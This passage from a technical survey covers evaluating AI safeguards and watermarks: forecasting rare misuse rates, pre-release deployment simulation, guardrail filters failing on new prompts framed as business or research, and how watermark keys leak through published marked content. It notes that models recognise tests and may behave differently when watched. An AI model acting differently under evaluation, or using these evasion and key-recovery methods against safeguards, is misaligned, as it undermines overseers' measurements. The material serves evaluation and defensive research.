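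When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes the share was 72%, and the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. To save computation, most experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is only a proxy for the probability of a useful harmful answer. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies, forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

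Jones and colleagues also calculate the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one reply. This is the repeated-attempts formula with a different probability for each query: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The result can be high even if no single query is likely to succeed. But the method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. They note that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model, and leave that case to later work.

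Their approach needs an elicitation probability for each query, which takes many samples to estimate by repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling, a standard statistical method that draws more samples where failures are common and reweights them to correct for the oversampling. They estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have had a 5% chance of containing a failure. This method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator can't use it on a private model. They could check it against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, but that check becomes unreliable for the smallest probabilities.

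Eshra and colleagues need only prompts and replies. They estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more likely ones. Suppose one prompt in ten produces a long reply, one in ten of those produces a very long reply, and one in ten of those produces an extremely long reply. Then one prompt in a thousand produces an extremely long reply, and the evaluator can estimate each step from a modest sample. They report estimates from as few as 200 model evaluations. However, they studied excessively long and repetitive replies, not harmful ones, and their computer-generated prompts may not resemble anything a user would type.

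*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., OpenAI, 2026) tested forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour against its behaviour after release. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After release, the team applied the same graders to the new model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and the paper says OpenAI has started using the method in its safety reviews.

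Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The team predicted that the model would pretend to search the web while using the browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, and estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The forecasts did better when rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, correctly predicting the direction of 84% of those changes.

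This is the strongest evidence that developers can forecast ordinary failure rates, because the team compared its predictions with real use. It does not extend to very rare events. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). They also say their forecasts are conditional on the traffic they sampled, which excluded business customers, people who access the models through other software, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

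### From noise failures to the nearest failure

A system's failures under random perturbation can indicate how small a deliberately chosen change would have to be to make it fail. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) worked out this relationship for image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each colour value, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The length of the noise is typically σ times the square root of the number of dimensions.

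Suppose the classifier is right on one side of a flat boundary and wrong on the other, and that the original image lies at distance d from the boundary. The only part of the noise that matters is the part that points straight at the boundary. That part is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has, and the classifier fails when it exceeds d. The failure rate μ is therefore Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is less than x. Rearranging gives the distance to the nearest failure:

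d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ at 0.1 and a failure rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest failure is 0.23 away. The noise typically has a length of 0.1 × √150,528, or 38.8. The smallest change that causes a failure is therefore about 167 times shorter than typical noise, which causes one only 1% of the time. This is because random noise is spread over 150,528 directions, while someone who knows the direction of the boundary can put the whole change into that one. For smaller images, with 3,072 dimensions, Ford and colleagues calculate a noise length of 5.54 and the same distance of 0.23.

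Making random failures much rarer increases the distance to the nearest failure surprisingly little. If the failure rate falls from 1% to one in a million, that distance only grows from 0.23 to 0.48. If a classifier made no errors on 1,000 noisy copies of an image, and its true failure rate were at the upper bound of 0.3%, the nearest failure would be 0.27 away.

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which real neural networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues checked it on several classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% failure rate and searched for the nearest failure. Most of the distances they found were close to the prediction. The largest deviation came from a network trained to resist crafted changes, whose nearest known failures were farther away than predicted.

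The formula estimates the distance to the nearest error but doesn't guarantee a minimum. In one example, a classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. The formula's estimate of the distance to the nearest such error was 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. Another search, which accepted any wrong label, found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. Randomised smoothing is a separate technique that adds noise so that its designers can prove a minimum distance.

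A related result holds for boundaries of any shape. Under Gaussian noise with failure rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of a failure. For a given failure rate, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest failure is greatest when the boundary is flat. This result does not bound the distance from the original image to a failure. Neither result transfers directly to text, which has no natural measure of distance.

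### A guardrail that failed on new prompts

Guardrail models are filters, built from language models, that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. The most accurate model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The margin of error for the smaller set is 8.2 percentage points, so the drop is too large to be explained by chance.

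Other models lost less. WildGuard-7B fell from 87.1% to 41.5%, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B from 56.2% to 49.7%. Some of these gaps come from the make-up of the two sets. The public set included hundreds of harmless prompts, while all but ten of the new prompts called for refusal. LlamaGuard-3-8B, for example, fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. It caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts across the whole test, so its lower score on the new prompts may simply reflect how few of them were harmless. This explanation doesn't work for Qwen3Guard-8B, which caught 82.0% of harmful prompts overall.

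Young suggests that models may have seen the public prompts in training but acknowledges that the data can't prove it. The new prompts also differed in style, often presenting a harmful request as business or research. Whatever the cause, the test shows that accuracy on one set of prompts can be a poor predictor of accuracy on another.

A more conventional robustness test would have missed the problem. Young also ran five of the models with seven templates for the instructions around each prompt. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only 1.0 percentage point across the templates, which Young took as a sign that the model had learned general concepts of safety. Yet it had the largest drop in accuracy on the new prompts, which phrased harmful requests differently.

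The study did not test adaptive attacks, despite the word "adversarial" in its title. Young wrote the new prompts in advance, choosing styles that seemed likely to work, and tested each one once on each model. An adversary who could revise a blocked prompt and try again might do better, so Qwen3Guard-8B's performance under attack could fall below 33.8%.

### What random tests are right for

Random tests are the right tool for questions about ordinary use. They can show whether a watermark will survive the compression that a website applies to every upload, how often a filter will block harmless requests, or whether an update has made a safeguard less reliable. For these purposes, deliberately difficult prompts can be misleading. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts based on a sample of ordinary conversations with forecasts based on prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused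 earlier models to misbehave. In the categories where they could compare the two methods, the forecasts from ordinary conversations gave the right direction for 92% of changes of at least 1.5-fold, compared with 54% for those from the difficult prompts.

Ordinary conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from every type of traditional evaluation, but only about 5% of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate could be too low, however large the sample.

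A random test can also show that a safeguard is insecure. If harmless-looking rewordings get past a filter 1% of the time, a person who knows nothing about the filter and submits 100 of them has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. The random failure rate therefore sets a minimum for what an adversary can achieve with a given number of attempts. An adversary who uses each response to choose the next attempt may succeed more often.

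Noise tests can expose some defences that only appear to work. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for image classifiers that other researchers had already broken. These defences had made failures harder for standard search methods to find but had not removed them, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues recommend noise tests as a routine check on new defences, partly because they are much easier to run than a thorough search for the nearest failure. The check can also raise false alarms. For example, one classifier of handwritten digits had become more resistant to small crafted changes but no better at handling noise.

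## Estimating what observed outputs reveal about a key

A watermark can survive every random disturbance in a test while its key slowly leaks through the marked items its owner publishes. Random tests cannot detect the leak because they count decoding failures, and the decoder still works. Cayre and colleagues showed how to calculate the leakage from a mathematical description of the watermark. The result is a security level, the number of observations an adversary needs to determine the key or estimate it accurately enough to use.

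### From entropy to the unicity distance

The calculation starts with the adversary's uncertainty about the key, measured by the key's entropy, H(K). If the owner draws the key from a set of equally likely keys, H(K) is the base-2 logarithm of the size of that set. A key drawn from 1,024 possibilities has 10 bits of entropy.

Observations make some keys less likely and rule others out. The entropy that remains after N observations is the equivocation, a term that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was already using in 1948. The leakage is the difference between the two, which information theorists call the mutual information between the key and the observations:

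I(K; O₁…O_N) = H(K) − H(K | O₁…O_N)

*A Framework for Partial Secrecy* (2010) interprets equivocation as the minimum amount of extra information someone would need from other sources to work out the secret.

On average, equivocation never rises as observations accumulate. Shannon's unicity distance is the number of observations at which equivocation reaches zero, meaning only one key fits everything the adversary has seen. Cayre and colleagues use this distance as the security level when the key is discrete, meaning it comes from a list of separate possibilities. If the observations reveal nothing about the key, the security level is infinite.

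In a small example from their paper, a program extracts eight bits from an image, 01001011, and the watermark replaces four of them with the message 1101. The key is the ordered list of positions 2, 8, 5, 3. The embedder writes the first message bit at position 2, the second at position 8 and so on, which produces 01100011. There are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 possible keys, so the key's entropy is 10.7 bits.

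Suppose an adversary sees the marked bits and knows the message. The three 1s in the message must be at three of the four positions that hold a 1, and the 0 must be at one of the four positions that hold a 0. Only 4 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 96 keys fit, so the equivocation is 6.6 bits and this single observation has leaked 4.1 bits.

### A watermark that replaces 64 of 512 bits

Cayre and colleagues analysed the same design, known as a substitution scheme, with 512 positions and a 64-bit message. There are 512!/448! possible keys, which gives an entropy of about 570 bits. The table shows the equivocation, calculated from their formulas, for three kinds of observation.

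| Observations | Marked items only, random messages (bits) | Marked items and their messages (bits, upper bound) | Marked items and their originals (bits, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 570 | 576 | 570 |
| 5 | 570 | 261 | 313 |
| 9 | 570 | 64 | 296 |
| 12 | 570 | 11 | 296 |

An adversary who knows the messages can find the position of each message bit by elimination. The true position always holds the right value. A wrong position holds it by luck half the time, so after N observations an average of 511/2^N wrong positions remain. The uncertainty about one message bit's position is therefore at most log₂(1 + 511/2^N) bits, and the uncertainty about the whole key is at most 64 times that:

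H(K | observations) ≤ 64 log₂(1 + 511/2^N)

The bound starts at 576 bits instead of 570 because the 64 positions are counted separately, without the rule that no two message bits share a position.

At first the bound falls by nearly 64 bits per observation, since each known message bit halves one list of candidates. At that rate, 576 bits would run out after nine observations, which matches Shannon's approximation of the unicity distance for such a system, log₂512 = 9. *A Framework for Partial Secrecy* notes that equivocation was useful to Shannon because the equivocation of the key has a roughly linear relationship of this kind with the length of the coded message.

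Nine observations do not quite determine the key, however, because about one wrong candidate per message bit remains on average. With more observations, the bound approaches zero but never reaches it. After 20 observations, the expected number of wrong candidates across the whole key is 64 × 511/2²⁰, or 0.03, so the adversary would have the complete key at least 97% of the time. The security level of nine is best read as a sign that a few dozen observations are more than enough to recover the key.

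An adversary who has only marked items learns nothing about the key if the messages are random. In the model, the extracted bits of the original and the message bits are all like fair coin tosses. A marked item is then 512 fair coin tosses whichever key the owner used, so the equivocation would stay at 570 bits even after a million marked items.

This protection disappears if every item carries the same message. The 64 positions in the key hold the same values every time, while the other 448 keep changing. After ten items, each of the other positions has a 1 in 512 chance of never having changed, so on average fewer than one of them would be mistaken for part of the key. Cayre and colleagues warn that this could happen when a seller marks a film with the buyer's serial number, because one film contains many blocks of video carrying the same number. An evaluator who counted the film as one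 observation would badly underestimate how much it reveals about the key.

An adversary who has the originals can see which bits the embedder changed, and every changed bit is at a position in the key. In each pair, about half of the 64 positions already held the right value by chance, so the first pair reveals 32 positions on average, two pairs reveal 48 and six pairs reveal 63. Cayre and colleagues take log₂64, which is six, as the security level here. But comparing the pairs does not show which position holds which message bit. There are 64! possible orders, so 296 bits of uncertainty remain no matter how many pairs the adversary collects.

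An attacker who knows the positions but not their order can erase a message and tell whether two items carry the same one, but can't read a message or write a new one. The owner can no longer rely on the watermark surviving, even though an equivocation of 296 bits would look very safe beside the 128-bit keys common in encryption. An evaluator should therefore report which operations the leaked part of the key makes possible, as well as how much of the key remains unknown.

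Equivocation is also a poor guide to the chance of guessing the key. *Measuring Secrecy by the Probability of a Successful Guess* (2015) objects that using equivocation to measure secrecy is "not well motivated operationally". Suppose an adversary is 50% sure of one key and considers the other roughly 2⁵⁷⁰ keys equally likely. The equivocation is about 286 bits, but the adversary's first guess has a 50% chance of being right. Effective key length, a later measure, is based on the probability of a successful guess.

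### Perfect secrecy of the message and of the key

Shannon called a cipher perfectly secret if seeing the encrypted text does not change the probabilities of the possible messages. He proved that this requires a key with at least as much entropy as the message. Cayre and colleagues define a similar property for watermarks, called perfect covering, in which seeing the marked content does not change the probabilities of the possible watermark signals.

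Perfect covering also protects the key. The key affects the content only through the watermark signal, so the content cannot carry more information about the key than about the signal. Perfect covering requires the original content to have at least as much entropy as the watermark signal. This differs from Shannon's condition for ciphers because the original content, rather than the key, hides the signal. The substitution scheme achieves perfect covering when its messages are random.

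Some researchers have used "perfect secrecy" for a weaker property. Comesaña Alfaro (2006), in *Side-Informed Data Hiding*, reviews Mittelholzer's earlier framework, in which a watermark is perfectly secret if a marked item reveals nothing about its message. Comesaña Alfaro objects that this definition ignores what several marked items could reveal about the key.

Some recent watermarks for diffusion models hide a message in the seed, the long list of random numbers from which the model generates an image. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) examines two of these, Gaussian-Shading and a design based on pseudorandom codes. Both encrypt the message, but someone who has everything in the system except the encryption key can recover the encrypted bits from one image and reuse them to impersonate the user, without decrypting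 them. The paper concludes that the carrier of the message has to be secret, which encryption alone does not achieve.

A claim of perfect secrecy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both what is secret and what the attacker observes. When messages are random, the substitution scheme keeps the key perfectly secret from someone who sees only marked items, but it has almost no security against someone who also knows the messages.

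### Why continuous keys need Fisher information

Many watermarks have keys made of real numbers, such as 0.317 or −1.204, instead of positions on a list. The entropy of a continuous quantity, called differential entropy, can be zero or negative even when the value is still uncertain. A number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 has a differential entropy of 0 bits. Halving the range lowers this to −1 bit, and for a number known exactly it is minus infinity. Because zero differential entropy does not mean that the key is known, Cayre and colleagues could not define a unicity distance as the point at which equivocation reaches zero.

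An adversary who observes a continuous key through noise never determines it exactly anyway. They only estimate it with a smaller and smaller error. Cayre and colleagues therefore turned to Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probability of the observations depends on the unknown value. If a small change in the value would make the observations much less likely, they pin it down well. For a single unknown θ, the Fisher information is the average square of the rate at which the log-probability changes with θ:

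F(θ) = E[(d log p(O; θ) / dθ)²]

By the Cramér-Rao bound, no unbiased estimate of θ, meaning one that is right on average, can have a variance below 1/F(θ). Fisher information from independent observations adds up, so N observations that each carry information F(θ) lower this limit to 1/(N·F(θ)).

Suppose an embedder adds the same secret number to N items, and the original values follow a bell curve with variance σ². The Fisher information is N/σ², so the variance of an unbiased estimate is at least σ²/N. With a variance of 100 and 400 items, the typical error is at least 0.5. (Cayre and colleagues' own version of this example has a stray factor of a quarter. Comesaña Alfaro derives the correct value, and the slip does not affect the results below.)

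When the key consists of many numbers, the Fisher information becomes a matrix, and its inverse limits the accuracy of all the estimates together. Cayre and colleagues define the security level, N*, from the rate at which this limit falls. They stress that it differs from the unicity distance, for which they use the same symbol. The adversary has the key at the unicity distance, whereas the security level only sets the scale on which the adversary's estimate improves.

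### The spread-spectrum result

Spread-spectrum watermarking spreads each message bit over all the numbers extracted from the content. The embedder has a secret pattern, called a carrier, for each bit, and adds or subtracts it depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. The carriers usually come from a random number generator that starts from a secret seed, so many people regard the seed as the key. Cayre and colleagues treat the carriers as the key, because someone who has them can use the watermark channel without finding the seed.

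For an adversary with marked items and their messages, the security level is:

N* = N_c σ_x² / γ²

N_c is the number of carriers, σ_x² is the variance of the original content, and γ is the embedding strength. The lower limit on the squared error in each carrier value is N*/N, so an adversary needs four times as many observations to halve the typical error.

With 64 carriers, a content variance of 400 and an embedding strength of 2, N* is 64 × 400 / 4, or 6,400 pairs of marked items and messages. If the carrier values have an average square of 1, the limit on the error after 6,400 pairs equals the carrier's own power, and after 64,000 pairs it is a tenth of that. An evaluator has to check this scaling before using the formula, because Cayre and colleagues describe γ²/σ_x² as the ratio of watermark power to content power, which fits an average square of 1, but also set the total length of each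 carrier to 1. Setting the length to 1 makes the individual values much smaller, so the adversary needs correspondingly more observations for the same relative accuracy.

Strengthening the signal in each carrier makes the mark more robust but lowers N*, because it helps both the decoder and the adversary. If the owner doubles the embedding strength to 4, each message bit stands out twice as far from the original content and any added noise, but N* drops from 6,400 to 1,600. Using 16 carriers instead of 64 has the same effect on N*, because each carrier gets four times as much of the watermark's power.

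Current designs still trade capacity against security. In Secure Neural Watermarking, Gesny and Giboulot divide the watermark's energy between a secret set of directions, which carries the message, and random noise in the other directions. One parameter sets this division, so any claim about capacity or security should include its value.

Cayre and colleagues were surprised to find the same N* for an adversary who has marked items but not their messages. This adversary can recover the carriers but not their order or signs, so they cannot tell which bit each carrier belongs to or whether adding it means 0 or 1. For more than one carrier, the result is an approximation based on the single-carrier formula, because the full Fisher matrix has no inverse when the order is unknown.

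Known originals help the adversary much more, because subtracting each original from its watermarked copy removes the content that was hiding the carriers. With 64 carriers, 64 pairs of originals and copies reveal the set of directions in which the watermark lies, provided their messages are different enough. Cayre and colleagues cite an algorithm that, given more than 64² (4,096) pairs, can then recover the carriers without error, except for their order and signs.

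Which of the two watermarks is more secure therefore depends on what the adversary observes. Against an adversary who knows the messages, the substitution scheme lasts for about nine observations and the spread-spectrum scheme for thousands. If the adversary sees only marked items with random messages, the substitution scheme leaks nothing about the key, while the spread-spectrum scheme leaks steadily.

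### What the adversary already knew

Comesaña Alfaro argues that Cayre and colleagues abandoned entropy for continuous keys too quickly. Differential entropy can be negative, but it still reflects the volume of the region in which the key probably lies. It also gives a lower bound on the variance of any estimate of the key, e^(2h)/(2πe), where h is the remaining differential entropy in nats. An evaluator can use this bound to calculate the minimum number of observations needed for a given accuracy.

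A second objection is that the Fisher calculation leaves out what the adversary knows about the key before seeing any outputs. Suppose that the carrier values come from a normal distribution centred on zero and that the content has 1,000 times their variance. After 100 observations, the Cramér-Rao limit is ten times the carrier's variance. But an adversary who guessed zero for every value, without seeing any outputs, would have a mean squared error equal to the carrier's variance. This error is below the limit because the limit applies only to unbiased estimates. When Comesaña Alfaro adds the prior knowledge to the Fisher information, the limit becomes 0.91 times the carrier's variance.

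The original method can make a watermark look much too safe when the adversary has few observations, but the correction matters less as observations accumulate. After 10,000 observations, the two limits are nearly equal, at 0.10 and 0.09.

Comesaña Alfaro also calculates the leakage directly. For one carrier of length L with variance σ_s², and known messages, it is:

I = (L/2) log₂(1 + N σ_s² / σ_x²)

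With the same ratio of 1,000, ten observations leak 0.007 bits per carrier value, 1,000 leak 0.5 bits and 10,000 leak 1.7 bits. Cayre and colleagues describe the leakage as growing in proportion to the number of observations, and extrapolating linearly from the first few would give 7.2 bits at 10,000. The true figure is lower because later observations partly repeat what earlier ones revealed. A linear forecast is therefore an upper bound, which is the safer direction for an evaluator to err.

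Comesaña Alfaro recommends reporting at least two of three quantities: the key's entropy before any outputs are observed, the leakage, and the entropy that remains. The third can be calculated from the other two. Leakage alone doesn't show how much uncertainty about the key remains. A leak of 10 bits barely matters for the 570-bit key of the substitution scheme, but it would leave only four possibilities for a 12-bit key.

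### Testing the assumptions

The formulas assume independent observations, but consecutive frames of a still scene contain nearly the same original content. If the frames also carry the same watermark, the adversary may learn little more from a thousand of them than from one. When the messages differ, however, the adversary can compare frames to cancel out the shared content, and may learn far more than the formulas predict. Dependence can therefore make the true security level higher or lower than estimated, so an evaluator needs to know how the observations are related.

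The spread-spectrum result also assumes that the original content follows a bell curve with a known variance. But neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so an adversary can partly predict the original from the marked image. Comesaña Alfaro showed that when an adversary has a good estimate of the original, the variance of the estimate's error replaces the variance of the content. If the same substitution holds in the formula for N*, an estimate that leaves a tenth of the content's variance unexplained would cut the security level from 6,400 to 640. An evaluator should use the variance that a capable adversary cannot predict, which may be much smaller than the variance of the raw image.

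Perfect secrecy depends heavily on the model too. Mathon, Cayre and Bas applied two watermarking methods with proofs of security to 2,000 holiday photographs and compared them with two spread-spectrum methods. Some of the security proved for idealised photographs did not hold for the real ones, and the highest class of security the researchers found achievable in practice fell short of perfect secrecy.

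All the calculations assume one fixed key. If the owner of the spread-spectrum watermark changed keys after every 1,000 items, nobody could collect 6,400 observations of any one key.

Gesny and Giboulot argue that changing keys is harder than many researchers assume. In their scenario, a company has to identify which user generated an image of unknown origin. If it has used several keys, each may produce a different answer, and the company does not know which to trust. Giving each user a separate key does not help, because the company would need to know who the user was to choose the right key. They therefore treat the key as fixed and let the messages vary. This is a sensible default, but a developer who rotates keys should get credit if the detector can still identify the right one. Checking several keys also gives unmarked images more chances to trigger a false alarm, so the evaluator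 should measure false positives with all the keys in use.

### Computing cost and missing estimators

A security level measures the number of observations needed and does not include the computing needed to use them. For example, two blocks of text and their encrypted versions are normally enough to determine a 128-bit cipher key uniquely, so the equivocation is practically zero. Yet nobody can find the key, because every known method requires searching an impossibly large number of candidates. A low unicity distance is therefore a warning sign, but it does not prove that anyone can break the system.

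The substitution scheme has no such computational protection when the messages are known, because the adversary only has to keep a list of candidate positions and cross some off after each observation. Spread-spectrum carriers are harder to estimate, especially if the messages are unknown, and the Cramér-Rao bound does not show whether any practical method comes close to the limit it sets.

Cayre, Fontaine and Furon (2005) took up this question separately in *Watermarking security part two*. They noted that their theoretical bounds do not describe the algorithms pirates would actually use, and that Shannon had likewise separated the unicity distance from the work an opponent must do. They tested estimators that separate mixed signals without knowing the messages, and found that these help an adversary recover spread-spectrum carriers from the leaked information. Perez-Freire and Perez-Gonzalez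 (2009) also combined theoretical and practical analyses in *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking Security*.

Bounds and successful experiments together give a range for the number of observations an adversary needs. If the model is right, a bound gives a number below which no estimator of the type it covers can reach a certain accuracy. A successful experiment gives a number that is enough for one particular estimator. The true requirement lies between the two, and a better method can move it towards the bound.

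Gesny and Giboulot define security against a named estimator, which makes the result easier to test but narrower. Their security ratio, η, depends on how many observations that estimator needs to beat random guessing. They calculate η for their own seed-based watermark against principal component analysis, a standard method that looks for directions in which data vary unusually much or little. At some settings, the watermark leaves the variance the same in every direction, so the method finds nothing no matter how many images it has. In those cases, they call the watermark "perfectly secure" against that estimator.

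This is weaker than Shannon's perfect secrecy, which rules out every estimator because the observations contain no information about the key. Two distributions can have the same variance but different shapes, so an estimator that responds to shape might succeed where principal component analysis fails. An evaluator who reads that a watermark has an infinite security ratio should check which estimator was used and whether anyone tried to estimate the key by other means.

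## Expressing key security as a single figure

Key length is a starting point for comparing two ciphers. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values and only one of them decrypts the message, so an adversary with no better method has to search through them. The owner of a watermark usually generates its secret pattern from a random seed, but Bas and Furon (2012) argue in *Are 128 Bits Long Keys Possible in Watermarking?* that the seed's length should not be used as a similar measure of security. The difficulty of guessing a watermark's key depends on the embedding and decoding methods, what the adversary has observed, and how robust the watermark is.

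### Why approximate keys work

Bas and Furon illustrate the problem with quantisation index modulation, a common way of hiding a bit in a number. The embedder rounds the number to the nearest point on one of two interleaved grids, one for 0 and the other for 1. The key is a secret shift that moves both grids along the number line. The decoder reads the bit by checking which grid has the point nearest to the marked number.

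Suppose the points of each grid are 8 apart and the secret shift is 3. The grid for 0 has points at 3, 11 and 19, and the grid for 1 has points at 7, 15 and 23. To hide a 0 in the number 12, the embedder changes it to 11. An adversary who guesses a shift of 4.5 expects the 0 points at 4.5 and 12.5 and the 1 points at 8.5 and 16.5. The marked number, 11, is closest to 12.5, so the adversary correctly reads a 0. Any guess between 1 and 5 works, which is half of the possible shifts. A random guess therefore succeeds half the time, even if the owner generated the shift from a 128-bit seed.

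A real watermark uses many numbers and can have a separate secret shift for each. If an adversary had to guess 128 shifts well enough to read every bit, the chance of success would be 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a watermark that has to survive compression usually includes error correction. If the decoder can correct up to 12 wrong bits out of 128, the adversary needs only 116 of the 128 guesses to be good, and the chance rises to about 1 in 2⁷³, a loss of about 55 bits of protection.

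The seed's length is still an upper limit on the key's security, because an adversary who knows the program can try to guess the seed instead of the pattern.

### Effective key length

Bas and Furon's alternative measure starts from the keys that would do the true key's job. In a zero-bit scheme, they call a key k′ equivalent to the true key k if a detector using k′ misses at most a small share, ε, of the content marked with k:

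K_eq(k, ε) = {k′ : P[detector with k′ misses content marked with k] ≤ ε}

The tolerated error, ε, is 5% in their calculations. They then define P(ε, N) as the probability that the adversary's guess, made after N observations, is an equivalent key. This probability is an average over the possible secret keys and observations. The effective key length, in bits, is:

ℓ(ε, N) = −log₂ P(ε, N)

A single secret shift in the quantisation example has an effective key length of 1 bit, because half of all guesses work. At 20 bits, an adversary guessing at random needs about a million attempts on average. If all keys are equally likely and only the exact key works, the effective key length equals the ordinary key length.

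An evaluator has to choose ε to suit the threat model, since tolerating more misses lets more keys qualify, which shortens the effective key length. An adversary who wants to check one important photograph needs a small ε, while someone looking for a few marked images in a large collection could accept a much larger one. The definition above covers detection. Bas and Furon note that a similar definition would cover keys that can embed a mark the true detector accepts, and an evaluator worried about forgery would need that version.

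They also assume that the adversary finds out after each guess whether the key works. An adversary without such feedback could hold an equivalent key and not know it, so the measure can understate security against that adversary.

In *A New Measure of Watermarking Security* (2013), Bas and Furon object that the previous approach considered only the embedding process, which is half of a watermarking scheme. Equivocation, for example, does not reflect how close a guess must be for the decoder to accept it. It can also stay high when one guess is very likely to be right. The adversary who is 50% sure of one key still faces an equivocation of about 286 bits, but the effective key length is only 1 bit.

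### Measuring the set of equivalent keys

Bas and Furon calculated the effective key length of two small zero-bit schemes. In both, the key is a direction in a 128-dimensional space. The detector treats the numbers extracted from an image as another direction, and reports a mark if the angle between that direction and the key, or the key's exact opposite, is small enough. The directions that pass form a double cone around the key. Bas and Furon set the cone's width so that one unmarked image in 10,000 would trigger a false alarm, which puts the limit at about 70 degrees. Few directions fall inside even such a wide cone, because almost all directions in 128 dimensions are nearly at right angles to any given one.

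The embedder pushes each image into the cone. If the image ends up well inside, it will also be inside a slightly tilted cone, so a slightly wrong key will detect it. The equivalent keys are therefore all the directions within some angle θ of the true key or its opposite. In n dimensions, the chance that a random direction is among them is:

P = 1 − I(cos²θ; 1/2, (n − 1)/2)

I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which here gives the share of directions that lie farther away than θ. With 128 dimensions, an effective key length of 100 bits corresponds to a θ of about 36 degrees. A random guess at such a key will almost certainly fail, but an adversary with some information about the key can succeed with a guess that is up to 36 degrees off.

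A probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is too small to measure by trying random keys, so Bas and Furon took 1,000 marked items, tilted the key until the detector missed 5% of them, and put the resulting angle into the formula. They checked the results with a simulation method designed for rare events.

The key length exceeded 100 bits for weak watermarks, those with less than about a quarter of the original content's power. It fell as the watermark got stronger, because a stronger watermark moves the content deeper into the cone, where more keys detect it. With one of the two embedding methods, a strong enough watermark puts all marked content exactly on the cone's axis. A random key then works at the detector's false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, so the key length is only 13.3 bits. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the minimum key length would be 19.9 bits.

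### The Broken Arrows calculation

Bas and Furon applied the method to Broken Arrows, the watermark they had designed and used in the BOWS-2 contest. Its detector extracts 258,048 numbers from a 512-by-512-pixel image and reduces them to 256 dimensions. That smaller space contains 30 double cones with mutually perpendicular axes, and the detector counts an image as marked if it lies inside any of them.

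For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the adversary already knows which 256-dimensional space the detector uses and has to guess only the 30 axes. This makes the adversary's task easier, so the result is a lower bound on the key length. With 10,000 marked images and a tolerated error of 5%, the estimate for one cone is about 35 bits. Finding all 30 cones then takes more than 30 × 35 = 1,050 bits.

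Bas and Furon's multiplication requires each guessed axis to match a particular cone, although the order of the axes does not affect the detector. Allowing for any order would lower the bound by about 108 bits. This does not change the conclusion, because the program generated all 30 axes from a 128-bit seed. An adversary could guess the seed with a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁸, so Bas and Furon give the effective key length as 128 bits. The seed's length is the right figure here because so few patterns are equivalent to the true one that a second seed is extremely unlikely to produce any of them.

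### What a dozen observations change

The 128-bit figure applies to an adversary who has seen no marked images. To find out how seeing marked items helps, Bas and Furon used their two 128-dimensional schemes to simulate an adversary who estimates the key from a few of them. The adversary uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which the items vary most, and takes that direction as the key. The simulation covered 100 million sets of marked items.

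The key length collapsed within 14 observations. Bas and Furon plot it on a logarithmic scale from 100 bits down to 0.001 bits. The adversary's estimate works 50% of the time at 1 bit, 93% at 0.1 bits, and 99.9% at 0.001 bits.

The number 14 should not be applied to other watermarks. The test marks were strong (the original content had only three to five times their power), and each scheme had a single cone. Broken Arrows has 30, so an adversary would have to separate images that belong to different cones. But the test shows that a key length calculated without observations can be almost irrelevant once an owner starts publishing marked content.

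The key length can fall even faster when the adversary knows the messages. In the example with a secret shift of 3, an adversary who knows that the number 11 carries a 0 can work out the shift at once, because 11 must be on the grid for 0. Practical versions of the method undo part of the rounding, which makes this inference less exact. Even so, *Practical Key Length of Watermarking Systems* (2012), by Bas, Furon and Cayre, reports that the key length rapidly falls to 0 bits per symbol when the adversary knows the messages.

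### The security ratio

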